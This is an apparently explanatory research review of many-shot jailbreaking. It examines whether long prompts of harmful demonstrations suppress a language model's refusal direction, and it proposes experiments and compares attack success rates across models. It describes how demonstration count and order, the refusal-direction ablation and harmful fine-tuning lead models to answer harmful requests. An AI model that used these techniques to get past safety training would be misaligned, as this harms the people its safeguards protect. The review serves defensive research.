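# Suppression of the refusal direction by long prompts of harmful demonstrations

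## Many harmful demonstrations, refusal and the refusal direction

In many-shot jailbreaking, a single prompt containing dozens to hundreds of examples of an assistant answering harmful requests leads a safety-trained language model to answer a final harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. The examples don't change the model's weights, so it refuses again in a new conversation without them. How the examples suppress refusal inside the model is less clear. The narrowest proposal is that they weaken the *refusal direction*, a single direction in the model's internal activations that normally triggers a refusal. Two broader, competing proposals are that the model picks up a task from the examples or that it takes on a different character.

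The attack exploits *in-context learning*, an ability that users want. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes it as learning from demonstrations in the prompt with no updates to the model's parameters. A *demonstration*, or shot, is an example of a request and an assistant's answer. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives a harmless case in which the prompt lists English words with their French translations, and the model then translates the English words that follow. In a *harmful demonstration*, the assistant answers a request that safety training taught the model to decline.

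A handful of harmful demonstrations usually has little effect. When Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, refusal held at five demonstrations and failed consistently at 256. Prompts that long were new. According to Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the typical context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) was about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the start of 2023, and some models had windows of a million or more a year later. Newer models differ considerably in their susceptibility. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) found that Google's Gemma-4-31B was susceptible, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was barely affected by as many as 128 demonstrations.

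Researchers measure the loss of refusal in two ways. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that a judge, usually another model, marks as answered harmfully. The *compliance rate* is the share that the model does not refuse, regardless of the answer's quality. The two can differ widely. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) describes an intervention after which Llama-3.1-8B refused only 1.6% of harmful requests, but 56% of its outputs were incoherent or leaked only part of an answer.

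Anthropic calls many-shot jailbreaking a special case of in-context learning. The main support for this is that Anil and colleagues found that performance on ordinary question-answering tasks also improves with the number of demonstrations along a power law, as jailbreaking does. They treat the match as "some evidence" of a shared mechanism, which seems about right. In their simplified model, two different mechanisms each produced power laws, so the curve alone is not enough to identify the mechanism.

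### The residual stream and the refusal direction

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes information along through a *residual stream*. Each token has a running vector, a list of numbers that starts as a representation of that token. Every layer reads from this vector, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the starting representation and everything the earlier layers have added. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its vectors have 4,096 numbers. The value of the vector at a given layer and token is an *activation*, written h below.

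Only attention heads move information between tokens. They read from the residual stream of one token and write to that of another, whereas the MLP, the other main component of each layer, works on one token at a time. A demonstration thousands of tokens back can therefore affect the answer only if attention heads carry information from it into the vectors at the end of the prompt and in the answer. All three explanations are claims about what information the heads carry.

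Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found the refusal direction by subtraction. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations of each group, layer by layer, at the tokens that come between the instruction and the answer. At a chosen layer *l* and token, the refusal direction is

r = (mean harmful activation − mean harmless activation) / (length of that difference)

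Dividing by the length makes r a unit vector, so it gives only the direction in which the two averages differ. Because the recipe contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, rather than refusals with answers, r could in principle encode only that a topic is dangerous. It is called the refusal direction because of its effect on refusal. Among all the candidate layers and tokens, Arditi and colleagues kept the vector that best switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, and this worked in 13 open chat models. Calling it "the" refusal direction is a simplification, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different types of refusal have different directions, though with a large component in common.

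Three operations on r recur throughout the research.

- *Projection*, h·r, is the dot product of an activation with the direction. It gives a single number for how strongly the direction is present, and *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), a study of AI agents, uses it as a refusal score for requests the model has not met before.
- *Ablation*, h − (h·r)r, subtracts exactly as much of r as the activation contains.
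- *Addition*, h + αr, adds a fixed amount α of the direction, whatever was there already.

Adding the refusal direction is one form of *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vector can also represent something other than refusal, such as truthfulness or a personality trait.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers each, and the mean activation is (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean has projection 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 onto r, and the harmless mean has projection 1.4. If a new harmful request produces h = (2, 6), its projection is 1.2 + 4.8 = 6, close to the harmful average, so the model is likely to refuse. Ablation subtracts 6r = (3.6, 4.8) and leaves (−1.6, 1.2), the part of h at right angles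 to r, whose projection is 0. For addition with α = 5, adding 5r to the harmless mean gives (4, 5), the harmful mean. Arditi and colleagues did the equivalent in real models, which then refused harmless requests.

### Three explanations

The narrow explanation, the *refusal-direction explanation*, is that harmful demonstrations lower the projection of the final request on r. In the example, the same request that scored 6 on its own might score 2 after a hundred demonstrations. Later layers then have little to turn into a refusal, and the model handles the request as it would a harmless one. This explanation requires no other change in the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, report a broadly similar drift. As they put more harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request, the request's activation moved step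 by step from the region of harmful prompts to that of benign ones. They plotted the drift on a plane fitted to harmful and benign prompts and did not measure projection on r. They also interpret it more broadly, holding that the demonstrations act like small fine-tuning steps on the same harmful examples, for the duration of one prompt.

On the *task explanation*, the demonstrations teach the model a rule, roughly "answer this kind of question in this form", which it applies to the last request. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, argue that in-context learning often compresses a set of demonstrations into one vector, which then affects how the model processes the new query. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that this vector is a weighted sum of the individual demonstrations. Refusal would disappear because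 it is not part of the task, just as a model in the middle of a translation exercise does not write a summary. The projection on r might stay high throughout but influence the output less than the task vector does.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition, in which the demonstrations call up a mapping the model already has from pre-training, from task learning, in which the model acquires a new mapping from the demonstrations. Larger models and more demonstrations improve task learning a lot but task recognition only a little. Anil and colleagues found that many-shot jailbreaking also strengthens with both, so it looks more like task learning. Chat models already know how to answer questions, so this is perhaps because safety training has made "answer a harmful request" an unfamiliar mapping. A model can also copy the form of the demonstrated answers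 without becoming willing to comply. Dai and Patel found that when every demonstrated answer began with the same neutral word, Llama-3.1-8B copied that word in 86.9% of its refusals.

The *persona explanation* is the broadest. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a long transcript in which the assistant answers every harmful request is evidence that the speaker is a different character, and the model continues as that character. Ackerman and Panickssery similarly describe the model as responding as if it were the "fake" assistant of the examples. Tone, stated values and behaviour on requests unrelated to harm would then change along with refusal.

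Some independent evidence suggests that character and refusal are related. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far role-play instructions moved models from their default character and then asked them a harmful question. Distance from the default correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (correlation coefficients of 0.39 to 0.52). However, the experiment did not use harmful demonstrations. Researchers look for character inside the model much as they look for refusal. A *persona direction* separates activations when the model shows a trait from those when it does not.

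These explanations are compatible. A change of character has to act on refusal somehow, and one way is to lower the projection on r. In the two-number model, suppose the demonstrations bring in a new persona by adding (0, −5) to the activation (2, 6). The result is (2, 1), with projection 2. The shift has lowered the projection by 4 and also moved the activation 3 units at right angles to r. A researcher could correctly report either suppression of the refusal direction or a change of persona, depending on which direction they measured. A task vector with a negative component along r would likewise both suppress the refusal direction and change the task. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) treat each demonstration as evidence for some latent concept, which can be a task or a character.

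A persona could also suppress refusal without changing the projection much. Zhong and Li extracted a persona direction for compliance in two models and found it close to perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. A step of length 1 along the persona direction therefore lowers the projection by only 0.18 or 0.28 at that layer. Yet steering along it cut Llama's refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%. They conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal, and that the persona blocks its expression in the late layers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) likewise treats a loss of refusal as a result of a persona shift. It found that the same amount of steering produced 95% compliance with harmful requests under an "evil" persona and 45% under the default Assistant. Neither result involved many-shot prompts,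 but they show that evidence of a persona change doesn't settle whether the refusal direction was weakened or bypassed. The narrow explanation is also correct only if the direction was weakened.

### Why the answer matters for defence

A short context window would stop many-shot jailbreaking, but Anthropic would rather not deny all users long inputs. A more targeted defence has to suppress in-context learning from harmful demonstrations without impairing other in-context learning. Anil and colleagues warn that this may be hard if the same circuits are responsible for both.

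The refusal-direction explanation offers the most hope on this point. If the demonstrations work by reducing the projection onto r, a defender could restore it to roughly what the request would have had on its own. In the example, adding 4r to (2, 1) brings the projection back to 6 and changes nothing perpendicular to r, which presumably includes most of what a model needs to learn translation from examples. The amount added would have to depend on the request, since adding a constant amount makes models refuse harmless questions. If the persona explanation is right and the persona acts downstream, this repair could fail, and the defender would have to keep the model in its default character, which would somewhat limit legitimate role-play. The task explanation is the hardest for a defender to act on, because the process to block would be the one that users rely on.

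Early evidence from defences is mixed. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse at the end of many-shot prompts. This nearly eliminated the jailbreaks in their tests, and the model did as well as before on a puzzle that it could solve only by learning from examples. Susceptibility to many-shot jailbreaks is therefore separable from in-context learning to some extent, at least in a small model and on prompts of no more than 8,192 tokens. They also tried steering the model with vectors that encoded whether the user or the assistant was speaking. These vectors either had no effect or disrupted ordinary in-context processing along with the jailbreak. Because the vectors encoded the speaker rather than refusal, this result is little evidence about whether restoring the refusal direction would work.

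## What each explanation predicts and how to tell them apart

All three explanations predict that refusal disappears as harmful demonstrations accumulate, but they differ on what else should change. To compare them, a researcher can place N harmful demonstrations before a fixed set of harmful requests and take four measurements as N increases. The internal measurement is s(N), the projection h·r of the final request's activation h onto the refusal direction r at a chosen layer and token. The other three are the refusal rate, the share of answers that copy a format from the demonstrations (such as a fixed opening word), and the model's answers when the final request is a harmless question instead.

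| Explanation | Projection s(N) | Refusal rate | Demonstrated format | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | Falls as N grows | Falls in step with s(N) | Need not spread | Answers stay the same |
| Task | Can stay near s(0) | Falls, most for requests like the demonstrated ones | Spreads along with compliance | Form may change, values do not |
| Persona | Falls if the character acts through r, stays near s(0) if it acts downstream | Falls, even for kinds of harm that the demonstrations left out | Can spread as a habit of the character | Tone, stated values and advice change |

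The refusal rate falls in every row, so counting refusals alone can't distinguish the explanations. Format adoption is also weaker evidence in models where a refusal overrides the format. Dai and Patel found that Gemma-4-31B used an agreeable opening phrase from the demonstrations in 52.1% of the answers in which it complied, but in only 0.1% of its refusals. In such a model, format adoption and compliance would rise together whichever explanation was right.

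Unrelated questions are more useful, since only the persona explanation predicts a change in the model's values. But they should be far from anything the model might refuse. When Arditi and colleagues removed r, scores on general-knowledge and maths tests barely changed, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each of five families. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

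### Why a falling projection is not enough

If refusal disappeared while s(N) stayed at s(0), that would be strong evidence against the refusal-direction explanation. A fall in s(N) is plausible given the drift that Chen and colleagues plotted, but it would be harder to interpret.

The fall in the projection may be a by-product of compliance rather than a cause of it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared hazardous open questions with their multiple-choice versions, measuring cosine similarity to the refusal direction, which is the projection divided by the activation's length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model mostly refused and about 0.035 to 0.038 for their multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 of benign prompts. These prompts contained no harmful demonstrations. The main trigger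 was the instruction to reply with a letter. Disabling ten attention heads that promote the answer letters raised the probability of a typical first word of a refusal from under 1% to about 5%, which suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. The low similarity could be a step in that process or just a sign that the model has settled on answering. Harmful demonstrations also impose a format, so the same doubt applies to them.

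The fall in s(N) may also be real and causal, but only as the last step of a larger change, such as the new persona in the two-number model. A plot of s(N) would look the same if the demonstrations had only weakened r.

The direction r may also mix recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. *HARC* (2026) separates the two and finds that jailbreaks affect them differently. A role-play prompt called DAN suppressed the refusal direction and left the harmfulness direction intact. PAIR, an automated method that rewrites the request, did the reverse. CodeAttack, which presents the request as code, suppressed both. A drop in s(N) could therefore mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or that it still does but no longer refuses. Measuring both directions would help distinguish these cases.

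### The restoration test

A more direct test is to undo the fall and see whether refusal comes back. The researcher first runs each harmful request alone and records s(0). They then run it after N demonstrations and, during that run, replace the activation h with

h′ = h + (s(0) − s(N)) r

This edit returns the projection of h onto r to its zero-demonstration value, leaving the demonstrations in the prompt and the component of h orthogonal to r unchanged. If the demonstrations suppress refusal only by lowering the projection, refusal should return. If they work by another route, such as a task vector or a persona acting downstream, refusal should mostly remain suppressed.

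No published study appears to have run this test on many-shot prompts. The closest match, *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026), applied the same formula to models with altered weights. Kabir and Tiganj made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B harmful by fine-tuning on harmful answers, by reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and by deleting the refusal direction from the weights. All three methods brought harmfulness close to the maximum, but the test could tell them apart. Moving the projection on each prompt towards its value in the original model strongly repaired the models with the deleted direction, partly repaired the ones trained by reinforcement learning, and had essentially no effect on the fine-tuned ones.

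Their result also bears on Chen and colleagues' comparison of many-shot prompts to fine-tuning. If the comparison holds, restoring the projection might do little. This is weak evidence, though, because the fine-tuned models had broader damage. The Llama version's score on a test of school maths problems fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, a drop nobody expects a long prompt to cause.

#### Why adding the direction is a poor substitute

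A simpler test, adding a fixed amount of r to every activation and counting refusals, would show only that r can cause refusal, because the addition makes models refuse harmless requests too. *AlphaSteer* (2025) gives the example of a model that declines to say who created the Superman cartoon character. An addition large enough to cause that refusal would probably also cause refusals after a many-shot prompt, even if the demonstrations had not affected r.

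*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) replaces the existing component along r with a fixed target value instead of adding a fixed amount to it. A setting of 1 moves every prompt's projection to the average for harmful prompts. This gives better control over refusal, but it also makes the model refuse a request for career advice. The restoration test therefore needs to set each request's projection to that request's own s(0). *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) similarly sets one model's projection on each prompt to the value in a model from another pretraining run.

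#### Where to make the edit

An edit in the wrong place can fail even if the refusal-direction explanation is right. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, ran Qwen2.5-7B on two-option questions, once with an instruction to answer and once with an instruction to withhold the answer. Copying the final token's activation from the answering run into the withholding run was enough to release the answer. Copying the final token's activation from the withholding run into the answering run produced no explicit refusals, but copying the last three tokens' activations produced refusals 84% of the time. These edits replaced entire activations, so an edit along one direction at one token is even less likely to be enough.

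The final request and the formatting tokens after it are identical with and without demonstrations, so the run without demonstrations provides a baseline for each of these tokens. It provides none for the words of the answer, because the model writes a refusal in one run and something else in the other. A reasonable test would restore the projection at all the shared tokens and repeat this at different layers, using each layer's own r. The choice of layer matters because a persona may act late. When Zhong and Li steered models towards a compliant persona, adding the refusal direction at an early layer did not bring refusal back, but adding it at late layers partly did. If restoring the projection brings refusal back only at late layers, that would suggest that the demonstrations interfere with the expression of refusal and leave its earlier computation intact.

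#### Controls

Any sufficiently large edit may disrupt the model's continuation of the pattern and let it fall back on refusing. To control for this, one can add a random direction at right angles to r, with the same length as the real edit. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied an attack that forces the model's answer to begin with an agreeable phrase. Adding a harm direction during the answer restored refusal on 48% of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B, against an average of 14% for random directions. Individual random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so testing one or two is not enough. Kwon also replaced the whole activation with an average from harmful prompts, which restored refusal completely. An average from benign prompts did the same, so the result is not evidence of an effect specific to harm.

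To test whether the edit pushes the model towards refusal in general, the researcher places harmless final requests after the same harmful demonstrations and restores each request's activation along the refusal direction to its value without demonstrations. The model should still answer. If it starts refusing requests for recipes, for example, the edit is doing more than returning the request to normal.

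Comparing harmful demonstrations with harmless ones of the same length and similar style helps separate the effect of harmful content from that of a long prompt. Dai and Patel made harmless demonstrations by having a model rewrite harmful requests as safe ones with the same general sentence structure, and they cut long demonstrations to a common maximum length. Harmless demonstrations can also change compliance in some models. When Dai and Patel added them to a fixed number of harmful ones, compliance with harmful requests fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, rose slightly in GPT-OSS-20B and did not change detectably in OLMo-3.1-32B. A researcher should therefore measure s(N) and refusal under harmless demonstrations rather than assume that both stay at their starting values.

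### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests with no demonstrations and 20% at N = 64, so the demonstrations have removed 78 percentage points of refusal. The *restored share* is the part of this loss that the edit recovers:

restored share = (refusal after restoration − refusal at N) / (refusal at zero − refusal at N)

If restoring the projection brings refusal to 95%, the share of lost refusal recovered is (95 − 20) / (98 − 20) = 75/78, or 96%. If the controls show no problems, nearly all of the loss depends on the lower projection. This would rule out a persona or task vector that acts mainly downstream of r. It would not rule out a persona that acts through r, because the edit would restore refusal in that case too. Asking the edited model unrelated questions could help detect such a persona. If the model refuses harmful requests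 again but still shows the tone and values of a different character, the demonstrations changed the character, and that change reduced refusal by lowering the projection.

If restoration brings refusal only to 35%, it recovers 15 of the 78 lost percentage points, or 19%. If random directions of the same length bring refusal to 30%, then 10 of those 15 points are a general effect of disturbing the model. Taken at face value, a low share means that most of the loss does not depend on the projection where the researcher restored it. This would fit a task vector or a downstream persona, but editing too few tokens or the wrong layer could also produce a low share.

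Running the edit in reverse helps with this ambiguity. The researcher takes each request with no demonstrations and lowers its projection from s(0) to s(64). If refusal stays near 98%, a fall of that size at that place has little effect, which counts against the refusal-direction explanation unless the fall matters elsewhere. If refusal drops to about 20%, the fall is enough to cause the whole loss. Together with a restored share of 19%, that result would suggest that the demonstrations both weaken the direction and bypass it, and that either is enough to cause the loss. Restoring the projection would then undo the weakening but not the bypass.

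### The ablation comparison

In the ablation comparison, the researcher removes r at every layer and token, measures how often the model answers harmful requests with no demonstrations, and then adds demonstrations with r still removed. The demonstrations can no longer work by lowering the projection onto r, so any further rise in harmful answers must come from another mechanism. If lowering that projection is the only way they work, the rate of harmful answers should stay constant as demonstrations are added.

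Removing a random direction is again a necessary control. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) used this control on Arabic requests written in Latin letters. Removing the refusal direction for ordinary Arabic eliminated refusal of these requests in three Gemma models, but removing a random direction did not. With many-shot prompts, removing a random direction should barely change the starting refusal rate or the effect of the demonstrations.

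If the attack success rate rises after ablation, the demonstrations might be weakening refusal directions other than r. That would be evidence against a single refusal direction, but not evidence for a persona. The demonstrations may also teach the model to write fuller answers, which would raise the attack success rate without making the model more willing to answer. The researcher should therefore report the compliance rate as well.

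The larger difficulty is a ceiling effect. If ablation alone already produces 97% compliance, demonstrations can add at most 3 points, so a second route would be very hard to detect even if it had a strong effect in an intact model. One remedy is to choose a setting in which ablation works only partly. For instance, after Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama-2 7B, the attack success rate was 79.9% without the model's default safety instructions but 22.6% with them, which leaves plenty of room for demonstrations to raise it.

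Another remedy is to measure log-likelihoods. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens, given the tokens before it. The researcher can compare the log-likelihoods of a fixed refusal and a fixed compliant answer, and the difference keeps changing even after the model's choice between them has stopped changing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the compliant answer has 97% of the two texts' combined probability after ablation and 99.9% once the demonstrations are added. The odds of compliance over refusal have then risen about 31-fold, from about 32 to 1 to 999 to 1. That would be strong evidence for another route, which a researcher who only counted refusals could easily miss.

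The restored share also depends on the scale used to measure refusal. Converting the four refusal rates in the worked example to log-odds, the logarithm of refusals divided by non-refusals, changes the shares from 96% and 19% to 82% and 15%. The conclusion stays the same here, but it might not with less extreme numbers. Dai and Patel model the log-odds of compliance as a linear function of the logarithm of the number of demonstrations (plus one). Under their model, the ablation comparison tests whether the slope for harmful demonstrations is still above zero once r is removed.

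Log-likelihoods can't replace reading the answers. The first token is an especially poor guide. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one jailbroken answer that began with a refusal and then complied, and another that began with "I", as refusals often do, but used it as a Roman numeral. Scoring a whole sentence is safer. Liu and colleagues found that it is easier to make a model less likely to give an answer than to get it to write a coherent refusal, so a restoration test could change the likelihoods a lot without restoring refusal.

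## Experiments that count refusals as demonstrations are added

Anil and colleagues, who introduced many-shot jailbreaking, measured it by counting harmful answers and by log-likelihood. They tested three behaviours: answering requests for help with misuse, such as deception; giving malign answers to yes/no questions about traits like psychopathy; and insulting people who had asked harmless questions. In most of their experiments, the demonstrations showed the same behaviour the final question tested.

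On misuse requests, Claude 2.0 refused with 5 demonstrations and answered with 256, and its rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. It adopted the other two behaviours almost completely. On the personality questions, about 128 demonstrations were enough to produce the behaviour in all five models compared, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

Something other than suppression of r must produce the insults. A harmless question should already have a low projection on r, so the demonstrations can't lower it much, and a lower projection would make the model answer the question, not insult the person who asked it. Demonstrations could still act through r when the final request is harmful, but that would explain only part of what Anil and colleagues observed.

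### A smooth curve behind a sudden change

The jump between 5 and 256 demonstrations looks like a threshold, but the log-likelihoods show no sudden change. Anil and colleagues took the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which is lower when the answer is more probable, and averaged it over many requests. It fell along a power law in the number of demonstrations n:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations)] = C n^(−α) + K

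C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the floor it approaches as n grows. If K is 0, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, with intercept log C and slope −α.

This produces an apparent threshold. For example, if a question has a one-word answer and we use the invented values C = 16, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer is 8 at 4 demonstrations, which is a probability of about 0.03%. It falls to 4 (1.8%) at 16 demonstrations, 2 (14%) at 64 and 1 (37%) at 256. Each fourfold increase in n halves the negative log-likelihood, but someone counting harmful answers would see almost none up to 16 demonstrations and then a steep rise.

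Anil and colleagues also tracked the curve while they trained models with supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Safety training raised the intercept, which made harmful answers less likely without demonstrations, but it left the slope about the same. In the example, doubling C to 32 moves the point where the negative log-likelihood reaches 1 from 256 demonstrations to 1,024, while halving α to 0.25 would move it to 65,536. They therefore wanted defences that reduce the slope, and fine-tuning did flatten it in later experiments.

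A raised intercept with an unchanged slope suggests that safety training changes where the model starts but has little effect on how quickly it learns from the prompt. All three explanations are compatible with this. Training may have strengthened a refusal signal that the demonstrations then weaken. Or, on a Bayesian account, it may have made a harmful character less probable at the outset without changing how much each demonstration counts as evidence for it. Relabelling the speakers in the demonstrations also changed the intercept but barely changed the slope, so what the model learns from the examples doesn't seem to depend much on the exact dialogue format.

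### Counts for newer models

Susceptibility now varies widely between developers' models. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) used 256 demonstrations as a baseline and reports average attack success rates of 0% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 2.5% for each of two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5. There appear to be no published many-shot counts for the models these developers have released since. A rate of 0% is also hard to interpret for a model that runs behind a company's interface, because a separate filter could have blocked the prompts before they reached the model.

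Chen and colleagues tested four slightly older models with 32 to 256 demonstrations. The attack success rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, and reached 10.7% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% in DeepSeek-V3. In Llama-3.1-8B it peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations, so adding more did not always raise the rate. However, the same 63.5% and 39.5% appear in the paper's main results for prompts with 32 demonstrations, so the peak rates are more certain than the number of demonstrations that produced them.

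Comparing counts across papers is riskier still. For GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 10% with 32 demonstrations, while He and Li report 0% with 256. The two teams used different prompts and mostly different judges, and the judge alone can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), attacks that translate requests into less common languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when keyword matching scored the answers and 2.7% when a language model did. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks. A trend within one experiment, where the judge stays the same, is much better evidence than a difference in success rates between two experiments.

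### Mixing harmless and harmful demonstrations

A model could pick up at least two patterns from a prompt made up entirely of harmful demonstrations. One is that the assistant answers harmful requests, and the other is that it answers requests in general. Dai and Patel separated these two patterns by mixing in harmless demonstrations, in which the assistant helpfully answers an ordinary request. They compared three hypotheses about the probability that a model complies with a final harmful request after b harmless and h harmful demonstrations.

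- Under the *total-count hypothesis*, only the sum b + h matters. The model learns that the assistant complies, whatever the request.
- Under the *harmful-count hypothesis*, only h matters. The model already answers harmless requests, so more examples of this tell it nothing new.
- Under the *joint-count hypothesis*, b and h both matter but are not interchangeable. Harmless demonstrations can raise compliance with harmful requests (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

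The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B, OLMo-3.1-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, with 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request appeared with two random draws of demonstrations, formatted as earlier turns in the conversation. The WildGuard classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or not, so the results are compliance rates.

To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel fixed the total at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 demonstrations and varied the harmful share from none to all. The hypothesis predicts that compliance stays flat as the share changes. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and a chi-squared test rejected the hypothesis for all three at every total. GPT-OSS barely responded to harmful or harmless demonstrations. When the harmless examples were closely matched to the harmful ones, the test could not reject the hypothesis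 for GPT-OSS at any total.

To choose between the other two hypotheses, they held h at 8, 16 or 32, varied b, and fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(h + 1) + β₂ log(b + 1)

The coefficient β₁ describes the effect of harmful demonstrations, and β₂ describes the effect of harmless ones. If β₂ is zero, only the harmful demonstrations matter. Harmless demonstrations amplify the effect of the harmful ones if β₂ is positive and dilute it if β₂ is negative.

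| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Fitted effect of 31 harmless demonstrations on the odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

The last column is calculated from the equation, in which going from 0 to 31 harmless demonstrations multiplies the odds of compliance by 32^β₂. In Llama, that would lower a 50% chance of compliance to 35%.

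The dilution in Llama and Gemma is large and very unlikely to be chance. The evidence for amplification in GPT-OSS is much weaker. Its p-value is 0.011, from a regression on about 42,000 answers to the same 1,404 requests. Answers to the same request are not independent, so a standard test that assumes independence will overstate the certainty of a weak effect.

#### What training changed in OLMo

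OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from different stages of training, so Dai and Patel could see when harmless demonstrations stopped having a significant effect on harmful compliance. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, β₂ was +0.092. Harmless demonstrations made harmful compliance more likely, as if the model had partly learned to cooperate with anything. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, β₂ was −0.011 and no longer significant. It stayed at about that value through the final stage, reinforcement learning.

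This suggests that preference training separated willingness to help from willingness to help with harm. However, the result comes from only one model family, and the training stages presumably differ in their data as well as their method, so the algorithm may not be the cause. The result does not conflict with the unchanged slopes that Anil and colleagues found after safety training, because those slopes describe learning from harmful demonstrations, while the coefficient that changed in OLMo describes the effect of harmless ones.

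#### The last demonstrations count most

The regression doesn't account for the order of the demonstrations, which also affects compliance. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations, Dai and Patel found the most compliance when the harmful ones came last. Putting them last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Putting them in the middle, with harmless ones on both sides, had about as little effect as putting them first. Compliance seems to depend on whether any harmful demonstrations are close to the final request.

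Defences that add text to the prompt show a similar pattern. Anil and colleagues placed demonstrations of refusal before a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations, and the attack success rate on deception requests fell only from 61% to 54%. Warnings both before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. Chen and colleagues placed a single demonstration of refusal at different positions in a prompt for Llama-3.1-8B. The attack success rate was 63.5% without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it after the final request. The 4.2% figure overstates the effect of recency, because a refusal placed after the final request also separates that request from the model's answer, so the model may be responding to a different conversation.

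Recency is a problem for any explanation in which the model simply adds up evidence about a task or a character, because a sum doesn't depend on order. It is easier to explain if attention heads give more weight to nearby demonstrations. But recency doesn't explain the dilution in the regression. There, Dai and Patel always put the harmless demonstrations first, so adding more of them did not move the harmful ones further from the final request.

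### Learning the format without complying

The task explanation predicts that compliance and the demonstrated format will become more common together, because both belong to the rule the model has learned. Dai and Patel tested this by starting every demonstrated answer with the same words, either the neutral "Answer:" or an agreeable phrase. The prompts had 64 demonstrations, and the main comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones.

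Llama copied "Answer:" in most of its refusals and used the agreeable phrase in 51.5% of them. In those cases it opened with an offer of help and then declined. The model had clearly learned something from the demonstrations about how to answer, even though it still refused.

Changing the mix of demonstrations separates format copying from compliance more clearly. As the share of harmful demonstrations rose from a quarter to three quarters, Llama's use of "Answer:" stayed between 86% and 92%, while its compliance went from 10.5 percentage points below the rate with no demonstrations to 17 points above it. Format copying was already near its maximum in prompts that made the model refuse more than usual. So for Llama, adopting the demonstrated form of answer isn't enough to suppress refusal. A simple version of the task explanation also looks wrong, in which refusal disappears because the model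 is doing a task that doesn't include it.

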